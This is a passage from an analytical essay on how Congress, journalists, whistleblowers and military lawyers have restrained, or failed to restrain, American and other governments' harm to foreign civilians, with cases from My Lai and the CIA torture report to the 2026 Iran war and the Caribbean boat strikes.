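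Democrats tried something similar as the 11 December deadline for funding the government approached. Senator Tammy Duckworth proposed barring spending on offensive operations against Iran unless Congress authorised them. In return, Democrats would vote for money to replace the weapons used in the war. Republicans seemed interested, but Senator John Kennedy called the ban "a fiction" because the administration already classes everything it does against Iran as defensive (Jewish Insider, *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope*, 2026). He said the ban would be acceptable if Democrats dropped their demand to also defund the blockade. In early December the two parties were still negotiating with the White House.

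A ban with such a large exception might change little, and withholding money is an imprecise way to stop a war even without an exception. The Pentagon estimated that the war had cost $48.3 billion by 13 November, roughly 5 percent of a year's defence budget. Senator Peter Welch warned that Trump could move money around within the Pentagon, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026). Refusing to fund the whole government would hurt Americans first. Representative Rosa DeLauro, a senior Democrat who wants the war to end, objected that "shutting the government down does not end the war", according to Rainey's *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (2026).

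### Wars that never start

The votes on Iran may understate Congress's influence, because a president who expects trouble from Congress may decide not to start a war. William Howell and Jon Pevehouse tested this in *While Dangers Gather* (2007) by studying American uses of force between 1945 and 2000. When the opposing party held more seats in Congress, presidents ordered major operations less often, and they were less likely to answer a crisis abroad with force and slower when they did. Howell and Pevehouse think presidents fear hostile hearings and critical speeches, which turn the public against a war and lead the enemy to think the country is divided.

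Howell and Pevehouse's findings are good evidence that legislatures can restrain a president without winning a vote, though presidents may also be more cautious for other reasons when their party is doing badly. The restraint comes from rivalry between parties, so it weakens when one party controls both the presidency and the legislature. This fits the start of the Iran war, when Trump's party controlled both chambers. Howell and Pevehouse found no such pattern for minor uses of force, and most drone strikes would count as minor.

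Britain's Parliament has stopped a military operation more directly. In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support a military response against the Syrian government. The Commons refused by 285 votes to 272. British governments have the legal power to use force without Parliament's consent, but Cameron said at once that he would respect the vote. Two days later President Obama, who had been preparing to strike, announced that he would ask Congress first. Congress looked likely to refuse, but before it could vote, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons.

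So a legislature can stop a strike if the government is willing to ask it and then obey. Theresa May did not ask for a vote before joining American and French strikes on Syria in April 2018. It is also unclear whether the 2013 vote protected outsiders. It spared the Syrians whom British missiles might have killed by mistake, but the proposed strikes were meant to deter further chemical attacks, and Syrian government forces used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. Many members were thinking mainly of Iraq when they voted, and did not want to start another war based on disputed intelligence.

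### Operations that Congress can't see

Congress voted on Iran so often because the war was public. By contrast, it ended the bombing of Cambodia more than four years after it began. The first 14 months of strikes were secret, the air force falsified its records to hide them, and most members of Congress learned of them only in 1973.

Two years later a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies, after newspaper reports that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The Church Committee also found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. President Ford banned political assassination by executive order in 1976, and each chamber set up a permanent intelligence committee. These were real gains, but Congress never wrote Ford's ban into statute, and later administrations held that it didn't cover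 killing suspected terrorists in an armed conflict.

Under today's law, the US president must approve each covert action in writing and report it to the intelligence committees, but he doesn't need their consent. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit the report to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two committees. These eight usually can't discuss what they hear with colleagues or ask their own experts about it. After one such briefing in 2003, on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he couldn't judge the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. He locked a copy in a safe as proof that he had objected.

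The eight members of Congress briefed under this arrangement can learn of harm to outsiders and may object to it, but they can't gather the votes to stop it. A briefing can even protect the executive, since officials can later say that Congress knew. Some secret military operations fall outside the legal definition of covert action, and officials report them to the armed services committees under different rules.

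Closer oversight is possible. From about 2010, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee met CIA officers every month to review drone strikes and watch video of them. In 2013 the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, said the strikes had typically killed fewer than ten civilians a year. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated far more, with at least 50 killed in Pakistan alone in 2011. The committee had tried to verify its own figures, but they came from the executive, and its staff could not visit the villages.

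### The Senate's report on torture

The most thorough intelligence oversight since the Church Committee concerned the CIA's secret prisons, where its officers tortured terrorism suspects after the attacks of September 2001. The full Senate Intelligence Committee first heard about the harshest interrogations in September 2006, hours before President Bush made the programme public. The committee opened a full investigation in 2009, after learning that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

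Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, but the full report of more than 6,700 pages remained secret. The staff found that the CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of whom didn't meet its own standard for detention. They concluded that torture had not been an effective way to get intelligence, and that the CIA had repeatedly misled the White House and Congress about this. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed that conclusion, and complained that the staff had not interviewed the officers involved. During the investigation CIA employees also searched computers that the committee's staff were using, and the agency's director later apologised.

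In 2015 Congress limited all American interrogators to the methods in the army's field manual, which forbids torture. The Senate approved the change by 78 votes to 21. The CIA had stopped using torture years earlier, and President Obama had banned it by executive order in 2009. The law did nothing for the people the CIA had already tortured, and no CIA officer faced prosecution over its interrogation programme. But the law made the ban harder to reverse, because a later president can cancel an executive order alone and would need Congress to repeal a law.

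Investigations like this are rare, and Amy Zegart explains why in *Eyes on Spies* (2011). Legislators want to be re-elected, but few voters or organised groups reward good intelligence oversight. Members also can't tell voters what they achieved by overseeing secret operations, as they could after working on farm subsidies. Zegart also blames Congress's own rules. Limits on how long members could serve on the intelligence committees removed people just as they became expert, and other committees controlled most of the agencies' money.

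Legislators oversee many other policies by waiting for someone to complain, as farmers do when a subsidy goes wrong. But the family of a man whom the CIA kills in Yemen has no representative to complain to.

### Costs at home or deaths abroad

In the Iran debate, most of the arguments against the war were about its effects on Americans. Senator Tim Kaine, who led many of the efforts to end it, said in November that costs were rising for "every American family" (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*). Duckworth promised that her funding ban would lower petrol prices and help rebuild military readiness (Anews, *Senate Republicans consider Iran war funding limits to avert shutdown*, 2026). In March Senator Chris Van Hollen did mention "mass civilian casualties", after first mentioning the danger to American lives.

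Politicians choose arguments they think will persuade others, so these speeches don't prove that members were indifferent to Iranians. The timing of their votes is better evidence. Anderson attributes the change between March and June to the war's growing unpopularity, the missed deadline and the success of candidates whom Trump had backed against sitting Republicans. Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran* that Senator Bill Cassidy opposed a resolution in March, supported one in June after losing a primary in which Trump backed an opponent, then voted against the later ones. It is hard to see concern for Iranian civilians in that pattern. The war's effects at home, party loyalty and Congress's own authority explain much more of it.

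The law on interrogation is the clearest counterexample. It mostly protects foreigners suspected of terrorism, who are about the least popular group a legislator could help. Senator John McCain, who had been tortured as a prisoner in Vietnam, argued that torture betrayed American values and put captured Americans at risk. Only the second reason is self-interested, and few members can have expected to gain votes by supporting the law.

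Yemen is a more mixed case. From 2015 the United States helped a Saudi-led coalition bomb the country, partly by refuelling its aircraft. Hardly any Americans were dying, so legislators had little to gain at home by objecting. In March 2018 the Senate voted 55 to 44 to set aside a resolution to end American involvement. In August a coalition air strike hit a school bus and killed 40 boys, and in October Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a journalist who lived in Virginia. The Senate passed the resolution in December, 56 to 41. Members cited the famine in Yemen and the murder, but thousands of Yemenis had already died by the March vote.

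The United States stopped refuelling the coalition's aircraft in November 2018, under growing pressure from Congress. Trump vetoed a new version of the resolution in 2019. Anderson notes that Congress later got some limits into annual defence laws that Trump needed for other reasons. Congress also voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed that.

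## Does exposure by journalists and whistleblowers change conduct?

Congress could argue about the CIA's prisons and the bombing of Yemen only because somebody had told the public about them. Journalists and their sources can meet the first of the three conditions, knowledge of the harm, but they have to rely on other people to stop it. Exposure changes conduct only if

1. someone inside sees the abuse,
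2. that person tells somebody,
3. a journalist believes the story and publishes it,
4. voters or powerful people react, and
5. the government changes what it does.

Even if each step had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole chain would succeed only about a third of the time.

### My Lai and Abu Ghraib

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. The army later put the number at 347, and the memorial at the site lists 504. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who saw the killing, reported it the same day. The brigade commander investigated and concluded that about 20 civilians had died by accident.

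The My Lai massacre became public because Ron Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about it from men who were there, wrote to about 30 politicians and officials in March 1969. The army investigated again and charged Lieutenant William Calley with murder that September, but newspapers gave the charge little coverage. In November the freelance reporter Seymour Hersh published the story. A week later, 20 months after the massacre, a Cleveland newspaper printed an army photographer's pictures of the bodies.

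Many Americans were horrified, but when a court martial convicted Calley in 1971 of murdering 22 people and sentenced him to life in prison, 79 percent of the people Gallup polled disapproved of the verdict. Some thought he was a scapegoat for his superiors. President Nixon quickly let him out of the stockade, and Calley served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest. The army charged about two dozen other men with taking part in the killings or covering them up, and convicted none of them.

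In 1974 the Pentagon set up a programme to teach soldiers the law of war and make units report suspected violations. But exposing the My Lai massacre did little to curb the ordinary use of firepower. In 1972 *Newsweek* reported that Speedy Express, an American operation in the Mekong Delta, had killed perhaps as many as 5,000 civilians. Nobody stood trial for those deaths. People are probably more easily outraged by a photographed massacre and a named lieutenant than by thousands of deaths spread over six months.

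Photographs mattered even more at Abu Ghraib, an American prison in Iraq where guards beat, stripped and sexually humiliated prisoners in late 2003. The Red Cross complained privately to American officers that autumn. The Associated Press published former prisoners' accounts of mistreatment in American camps in November, but few people paid attention. On 13 January 2004 Joseph Darby, a reservist in the military police, gave army investigators a disc of pictures the guards had taken of themselves. CBS broadcast some of them on 28 April, after holding them for two weeks at the request of America's top general.

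Courts martial convicted eleven soldiers. The longest sentence was ten years, and no officer went to prison. In November 2024, a jury ordered CACI, a company that had supplied interrogators, to pay $42 million to three former prisoners who had first sued 16 years earlier.

Congress responded to the Abu Ghraib photographs in 2005 by limiting military interrogators to the army's field manual and banning cruel treatment by any agency. The CIA's conduct was harder to change. The Justice Department published a memo in December 2004 that called torture abhorrent, but in May 2005 its lawyers secretly advised the CIA that the agency's harshest methods, including waterboarding, were lawful. The scandal improved the rules for the military prisons the public had seen in photographs, but the CIA's secret prisons stayed open.

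### Torture that leaves no marks

In *Torture and Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Darius Rejali traces how torture methods spread during the twentieth century and argues that democracies have long hidden their use of torture. Police and soldiers in Britain, France and the United States pioneered many of the methods that leave few lasting marks, such as electric shocks, forced standing and sleep deprivation. Rejali calls this *clean torture* and attributes it to public monitoring. A prisoner with burns can show them to a doctor, a reporter or a judge, but a prisoner who was forced to stand for two days has only his word, which people find easy to doubt.

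Rejali also found that dictatorships adopted clean methods when international human rights groups began to watch them, mainly from the 1970s. This suggests that torturers respond to monitoring itself, whatever the type of government, and that democracies differed in having more of it and having it earlier.

His finding is evidence of restraint because it shows that torturers fear exposure enough to change what they do. As a result, some prisoners escape maiming or death. But the change also makes later torture harder to expose. Suppose soldiers torture 100 prisoners a year, and doctors find scars on all of them. After a newspaper reports this, the soldiers scar only 20 prisoners a year but torture another 60 with methods that doctors can't detect. The doctors' records would show an 80 percent fall in torture, when it had fallen by only 20 percent.

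The real numbers are unknown, because Rejali's evidence covers which methods torturers used, not how many people they tortured. A fall in *recorded* abuse is therefore weak evidence that monitoring works, unless the monitors can also detect clean methods, which leave few marks.

Governments can also lower the reported civilian toll of air strikes by changing whom they count. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. The Pentagon did publish a total for 2025 that embarrassed it, but CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that this total leaves out everyone who died in its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific.

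### The air strike files and the civilian harm plan

On 29 August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents the survivors, told a Senate committee that the government kept up false allegations against the dead for 19 days (Shamsi 2022, *Statement of Hina Shamsi*). The government admitted the mistake a week after The New York Times published evidence that the targeted driver was an aid worker.

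That December the newspaper published a much larger investigation by Azmat Khan. The law entitled her to request the Pentagon's own assessments of reported civilian deaths, so she didn't need a whistleblower. She obtained more than 1,300 of them through freedom of information requests and lawsuits, mostly about deaths in Iraq and Syria, and visited the sites of about 100 strikes. The files described poor intelligence, rushed targeting and children whom nobody had noticed before the strike. None recorded a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action.

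On 27 January 2022, 40 days later, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. Journalists deserve only part of the credit. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, notes that Congress had required a policy on civilian casualties in 2018 and that nine official studies since 2013 had informed the plan. But the Pentagon had still not issued the policy when the Times published its investigation. The reporting probably didn't give officials the idea for the plan, but it made further delay embarrassing.

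Politicians disagreed about how much should change. UPI reported that at the Senate hearing in February, Dianne Feinstein wanted the government to publish more about its strikes, while Lindsey Graham couldn't believe that his colleagues were discussing "neutering the drone program".

Austin released the plan in August 2022, with 133 actions that the Pentagon was supposed to finish by the end of September 2025. Specialists at each major command would map where civilians lived and what services they depended on. Red teams would look for reasons to doubt that a proposed target was what analysts thought it was. A shared database would record every report of harm, and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train people and study mistakes. By February 2025, the watchdog found, the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives. It had also lost time through slow hiring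 and a steering committee that took until December 2024 to decide who was responsible for what.

Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in January 2025, considered the civilian-protection work "woke", according to a ProPublica investigation published by Defense One, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). He asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington and closing the programme. Nine chose the smallest cut, and two rejected all three options. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, warned that cuts would make its forces more likely to misidentify targets.

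Hegseth cut the programme much further than they wanted. By the time the Iran war began, its staff had shrunk from just under 200 to about two dozen, and Central Command had only one of its 16 specialists left. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report Revealing Violations*, by an employee of the campaign group CIVIC, gives a lower starting figure of more than 160 staff but also reports a cut of about 90 percent.

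The watchdog's May 2026 review found that the steering committee had not met since December 2024 and that the army had stopped paying for the database months before its planned launch. The Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives. Hegseth had not announced a formal decision, but commands had stopped working on the programme because they expected to lose it. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation (Military Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026). Representative Adam Smith replied that the programme "seems like it's being gutted".

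Congress had written the Center into law, so Hegseth couldn't abolish it. In May 2025, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law. The Pentagon told the watchdog that it was obeying the law because the Center was still open and staffed. Wes Bryant, who used to run the Center's assessments of civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the Center's remaining work had almost no influence on operations.

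The cuts also made new exposures harder. When the British monitoring group Airwars tried to give Southern Command evidence of civilian casualties, the command replied that it had no means of handling such reports, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. When a senator asked about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on schools and hospitals, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the war in Iran, said his staff had not looked into them. Five days later, as Just Security recounts, he testified that after a weekend's work they could link only one of the strikes, on a school in Minab, to American forces.

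It is unclear how many deaths the cuts to the programme caused, if any. An air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025, when the programme was already collapsing, killed 153 civilians by the Pentagon's own count, but nobody has shown how many would have died if the programme had been at full strength. The best evidence that it worked is that commanders wanted to keep it, since they had no obvious reason to defend an office that only slowed them down.

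Publicity about deaths in Yemen and Iran has started to create pressure to rebuild the programme. In April 2026 a senior Pentagon official proposed restoring it with 70 staff, and Defense One reported in August that this might soon happen. But *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States sent nobody in September when a group it had helped to found met to discuss protecting civilians. Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee from January, which would let him call more hearings (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). In this case a newspaper proved the harm and the government changed its conduct, but most of the reform lasted less than three years.

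### Punishing sources and restricting reporters

American law protects soldiers and intelligence employees who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress, but not those who give classified documents to a reporter. The Espionage Act of 1917 has no exception for revealing a crime, and judges have not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. Daniel Hale, a former air force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents on drone killings, which showed that during one five-month period in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten of the people killed by air strikes were not the intended targets. In 2021 a judge sentenced Hale to 45 months in prison, a month before the Kabul strike, for which the Pentagon punished nobody.

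Governments need some secrets, since a leaked document can identify an informer. But the law that protects them also deters sources whose documents endanger nobody. Even people who use the official channels can suffer for it. Darby reported the Abu Ghraib pictures to army investigators. After Donald Rumsfeld named him on television, he faced threats and couldn't safely go home.

The Pentagon has also tried to control the reporters who cover it. Michigan Public's *U.S. judge rules against Pentagon restrictions on press coverage* (2026) reported that a September 2025 policy required them to pledge not to gather information that officials hadn't authorised for release, even if it was unclassified. Nearly the whole Pentagon press corps handed in their badges instead. The New York Times sued, and on 20 March 2026 Judge Paul Friedman ruled that the policy was unconstitutional and meant to weed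 out "disfavored journalists". The Pentagon then closed the reporters' workspace and required escorts inside the building. In April Friedman found that this violated his order, according to *Federal judge* (2026) from RCFP, a press freedom group.

The D.C. Circuit has let the Pentagon keep its escort policy for reporters for now, most recently in a 2–1 ruling in July (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*, 2026). At another hearing in November, one judge said the Pentagon had "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing" (Dreid, *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*, 2026). President Trump also barred more than 70 CNN, MS NOW and Politico journalists from the White House. A judge he had appointed blocked the ban in October because it punished them for their coverage (KJZZ, *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House*, 2026).

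These rules may do less damage than the prosecutions. My Lai, Abu Ghraib and the air strike files all came to light without reporters needing access to the Pentagon. Reporters who refused the pledge kept covering the military, according to an Associated Press story reposted by the Canadian group FIPA, and ProPublica still found officials willing to describe Hegseth's memos. But an official is less likely to mention a worrying strike to an escorted reporter. A Human Rights Watch witness told Congress that facts about military AI have often come from investigative reporters and whistleblowers rather than from the government (Military Times).

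### Which victims make the news

Stories about foreign victims also compete with other news for space. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They found that a disaster in Africa had to kill about 45 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to have the same chance of appearing on American television news.

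Disasters that happened during the Olympic Games, when the news had less room for them, were less likely to receive American aid. The Games didn't change how much help the victims needed, so the coverage itself must have made a difference. This is good evidence that publicity can lead a government to help outsiders, though very unevenly. Killing by one's own government is different because editors have more reason to cover it and officials have more reason to hide it.

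In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky found that major American news organisations gave more coverage to one priest murdered by communist Poland's secret police than to 100 religious workers murdered in Latin America, many of them by forces friendly to the United States. Herman and Chomsky picked the cases to make their point, and the Polish killers' public trial kept that story in the news. But if the pattern is general, voters are especially unlikely to be troubled by the victims of a compliant dictator whom their government supports.

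### What autocracies hide

Democracies and dictatorships can both hide a massacre for decades. Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners in 1940, many of them in the Katyn forest, and Moscow blamed the Germans until 1990. American soldiers killed a large number of South Korean refugees at No Gun Ri in July 1950, and the killings became widely known only in 1999, when Associated Press reporters tracked down veterans and military records. Survivors had tried to speak earlier, but South Korea's dictators silenced them.

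The difference is clearer in a more recent case. In spring 2022 Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv. The world saw the bodies within days of the Russian retreat, far sooner than it saw the pictures from My Lai, but only because Ukraine had retaken the town. The Russian government called the evidence fake, and President Putin awarded an honorary title to a brigade that Ukraine accused of taking part. Hersh won a Pulitzer Prize for reporting on My Lai, whereas a Moscow court sentenced the politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for talking about the Bucha killings online.

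Autocracies have whistleblowers too. A Syrian military police photographer code-named Caesar smuggled out pictures of at least 6,786 people who had died in government custody. He had to flee the country in 2013 before anyone could publish the pictures. The government that killed these people, nearly all of them its own citizens, stayed in power for another 11 years.

We can compare only the abuses that came to light, and these may not be typical of either kind of state. Still, these autocracies' crimes were exposed mainly by enemies, defectors or the fall of the regime. German troops found the graves at Katyn, and Ukrainian troops found the bodies in Bucha. A dominant dictatorship would have no rival able to retake territory from it, so its abuses might stay hidden much longer than those of a democracy whose own reporters can demand and publish government files.

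## Do officers and military lawyers refuse unlawful force?

The officers who plan a strike and the lawyers who advise them know about it beforehand, while reporters usually learn about a killing after it has happened. If enough officers and lawyers refuse to take part, the intended victims may live.

Under US military rules, soldiers must obey lawful orders and presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. In Lieutenant Calley's appeal over the My Lai massacre, the highest military court held that following orders is no defence if a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was unlawful. Lawyers call such an order *manifestly unlawful*. An Israeli court used a similar test after border police shot dead about 50 Arab citizens of Israel at Kafr Qasim in 1956 for breaking a curfew they hadn't heard about. The court said that a "black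 flag" flies over such an order. Officers in nearby villages had received the same order but let people go home.

This duty covers the worst crimes but gives soldiers little reason to refuse a doubtful order. Suppose a drone pilot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a strike he has been ordered to carry out is unlawful. If he obeys and the order turns out to be unlawful, he has a defence as long as its unlawfulness wasn't obvious. If he refuses and the order turns out to be lawful, a court martial can convict him, so he is safer obeying.

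### What a judge advocate does

Few pilots can judge the law for themselves, so the American military gives its commanders uniformed lawyers, called *judge advocates*. If commanders were considering a strike on the mechanic in Yemen, a judge advocate could affect the decision at several stages:

1. Before the operation, she helps write the rules of engagement, which set out whom the forces may attack and who must approve it.
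2. When analysts propose the mechanic as a target, she asks what shows that he belongs to the armed group and doesn't just repair its trucks.
3. When planners choose the weapon and the time, she weighs the expected civilian deaths against the military advantage, and may suggest a smaller missile or an emptier road.
4. During the strike, she can advise the commander to stop if a child gets into the truck.
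5. Afterwards, she advises on investigations and compensation, and judge advocates may prosecute anyone who broke the law.

A military lawyer can't veto a strike. The commander decides, whatever the lawyer recommends, as former judge advocate Dan Maurer explains in Raw Story's *Trump admin breached a 'red line you cannot cross'*. But since 2004 federal law has forbidden Pentagon officials to interfere with the lawyer's independent advice.

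### Evidence that lawyers and training help

The law professor Laura Dickinson (2009) interviewed military lawyers who had served alongside troops, mostly in Iraq and Afghanistan, for *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield*, published in 2010. She concluded that military lawyers are most likely to make commanders comply with the law if they work closely with the troops, believe in the rules, answer to senior lawyers as well as to the commander, and can help to reward or punish people. A lawyer who isn't consulted until the aircraft is in the air has little chance of changing the plan, and one whose career depends only on the commander may not try. The interviews are good evidence of how lawyers gain influence, but the lawyers were describing their own work and had a motive to believe it mattered.

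The political scientist Andrew Bell studied whether training changes officers' views. *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* (Bell 2022) compares the military academy at West Point with ROTC, a part-time programme at civilian universities. His summary for the Red Cross (Bell 2024) adds a three-month officer school and covers 1,126 trainees in all. He asked them, for example, whether they would risk their unit's safety to limit civilian deaths.

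New trainees in all three programmes were ambivalent or put their unit's safety ahead of civilians'. Cadets finishing at West Point put civilians first, while trainees finishing the two programmes with less instruction in the law of war answered this question much as new trainees did. They were, however, more willing than new trainees to give up a military advantage to spare civilians. Civilian students showed no such shift during university, so growing up probably doesn't explain it. But West Point differs from ROTC in many ways besides its hours of legal instruction, and Bell surveyed different people at the start and end of training.

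Bell also surveyed army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan. They reported that leaders trained at West Point enforced the law of war more than other leaders, but were no stricter about other rules. Units whose leaders stressed protecting civilians also gave it a higher priority, even after Bell accounted for discipline and enemy threat. This evidence is weakened because the same veteran rated both the leader and the unit, and someone proud of his service might rate both highly. There was also no count of the civilians the units killed.

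Politics as well as training may influence officers. Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed cadets in 12 ROTC battalions and found that those who leaned Democratic generally gave civilian protection more weight than those who leaned Republican.

*Most troops understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (Carpenter and Santoso, 2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of 818 active-duty troops, in which only 9 percent said they would obey any order. Another 9 percent didn't know, and 2 percent declined to comment. The remaining 80 percent understand their duty to disobey illegal orders, according to UMass Amherst (2025). When asked to describe an unlawful order in their own words, 26 percent mentioned harming civilians, the most common answer.

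Troops gave less reassuring answers about particular orders. Of those asked first about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 percent said they would obey. If 80 percent of this group also recognised the duty to disobey unlawful orders, at least 49 percent recognised it and would still drop the bomb. Among troops who had first written about unlawful orders, the share who would obey fell, but only to 56 percent. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. So a lawyer who speaks up at the right moment might change some decisions.

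### Lawyers who make force easier

David Kennedy, a legal scholar, argues in *Of War and Law* (2006) that military law is now used to justify force as well as to limit it. A commander who has legal approval can tell himself, his troops and the public that the deaths were acceptable, and nobody in particular feels responsible for them. In *The War Lawyers* (2020), the geographer Craig Jones makes a similar argument about American and Israeli lawyers who advise on air strikes. Jones (2021) adds that the limits set by law do not always help people tell right from wrong, particularly in decisions to kill.

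Military lawyers interpret the law differently from humanitarian lawyers. Luban argues in *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law* (2013) that military lawyers start from military necessity and assume the law must accommodate it, while humanitarian lawyers start from human dignity.

Legal advice can restrain a commander and still increase the number of strikes. Suppose a commander is considering ten strikes. Without legal advice, he would order six and drop the other four because he fears they might be illegal. His lawyer stops one of the six but clears three of the four. She has prevented an unlawful killing, as Dickinson would expect, and he now orders eight strikes instead of six, as Kennedy and Jones would expect. To find out which effect is larger, we would need to know what commanders would have done without lawyers, and we can't learn that from the interviews.

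Restraint also depends on which lawyers a government listens to. In early 2003 the top lawyers of the army, navy, air force and marines wrote memos objecting to harsh interrogation methods that the Pentagon was considering for prisoners at Guantanamo. Civilian lawyers at the Justice Department had advised that such methods could be legal, and the Pentagon relied on their advice.

### The boat strikes

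On 2 September 2025 the American military attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs from Venezuela, killing all 11 people on board. The United States had usually stopped such boats and arrested their crews. Police may kill a suspect only to prevent an immediate threat to life, but in a war soldiers may attack enemy fighters who aren't threatening anyone at that moment. The Trump administration therefore argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with the drug cartels, that it was defending itself against an armed attack, and that the people on the boats were "unlawful combatants".

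The argument for this theory is that imported drugs kill many Americans. But smugglers sell drugs to make money, and Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign* rejects the claim that there is an armed conflict. It suggests that the same reasoning could make selling tobacco, which kills about 480,000 Americans a year, count as an attack. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* reports that much of the fentanyl behind the overdoses comes overland from Mexico.

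Two men survived the first explosion that day. The Intercept (2025) reports that they climbed onto the overturned hull and waved their arms while an American aircraft filmed them. For about 45 minutes, Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, sought guidance from his top legal adviser, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, on whether he could lawfully attack them again. Her answer isn't public, but Bradley ordered another strike, and the people under his command obeyed, killing both men. The Pentagon and several Republicans in Congress say the men may still have been in the fight. But the Pentagon's own law of war manual lists an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

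In August 2025, before the strikes began, Colonel Paul Meagher raised legal concerns about them, according to an NBC News report described by Common Dreams. Meagher was the senior judge advocate at Southern Command, which oversees the strikes. The Independent notes that more senior officials can overrule such advice. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised concerns up the chain of command.

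The administration relied on an opinion from the Justice Department instead. A senior official told the Washington Post, as quoted by Just Security, that the opinion recorded the unanimous view of a "restricted" group of four career lawyers, two of them in uniform, and four political appointees. Unanimity means little if officials chose the members because they would agree. The opinion reportedly also said that troops who took part would not face prosecution later, which would reassure a pilot who had doubts.

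Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already weakened the senior lawyers a worried judge advocate could turn to. He fired the top lawyers of the army and air force in February 2025 to avoid "roadblocks" to the president's orders, according to The Intercept. Rutledge says in ProPublica's *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* that Hegseth also fired the navy's top lawyer. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law quotes Hegseth as wanting "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Maurer, a former judge advocate, argues in *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?* (2025) that military lawyers would probably have advised against the first strike.

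*Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that roughly 600 other military lawyers left their usual work to serve as immigration judges or special prosecutors. *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) reports that Republican lawmakers removed a provision to limit such assignments. Nobody has shown that these assignments left a commander without advice.

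Admiral Alvin Holsey, the head of Southern Command, retired in December 2025, two years early. He reportedly had concerns about the legality of the strikes, according to Just Security, but gave no public reason for leaving. Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced in 2026 that he would leave nearly a year early. He told ProPublica that he wanted to live with his wife again, so his departure isn't good evidence of protest. The press has reported objections and early retirements, but no case of an officer refusing to fire.

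The strikes continued, and the 73rd that the military has disclosed killed six people on 30 November 2026. That brought the total to at least 246 by the Associated Press's count and 249 by UPI's, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The pace slowed from nearly two strikes a week in the first 11 weeks to about one a week over the following year. Several things could explain this, including fewer smugglers willing to go to sea. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised in September 2026 to seek allies' approval for strikes, though he kept the option of acting alone.

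There is slightly better evidence that someone inside the military improved the treatment of survivors. After a strike on 16 October 2025, the navy picked up two survivors and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. After another strike later that month, Southern Command started a search for a survivor. The second attack of 2 September didn't become a public scandal until the end of November, so the scandal can't explain the change. Lawyers or officers may have insisted on it, or officials may have wanted to avoid awkward questions about prisoners.

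Courts and investigators have been slow. Relatives of two Trinidadians killed in the strikes sued in January 2026, and Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) reports that Ecuadorian fishermen filed the first lawsuit by survivors in November. Ecuador's navy had inspected their boat hours before the attack and found no contraband. CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* reports that the Pentagon's watchdog is reviewing whether commanders followed the usual targeting process, but not whether the strikes are legal.

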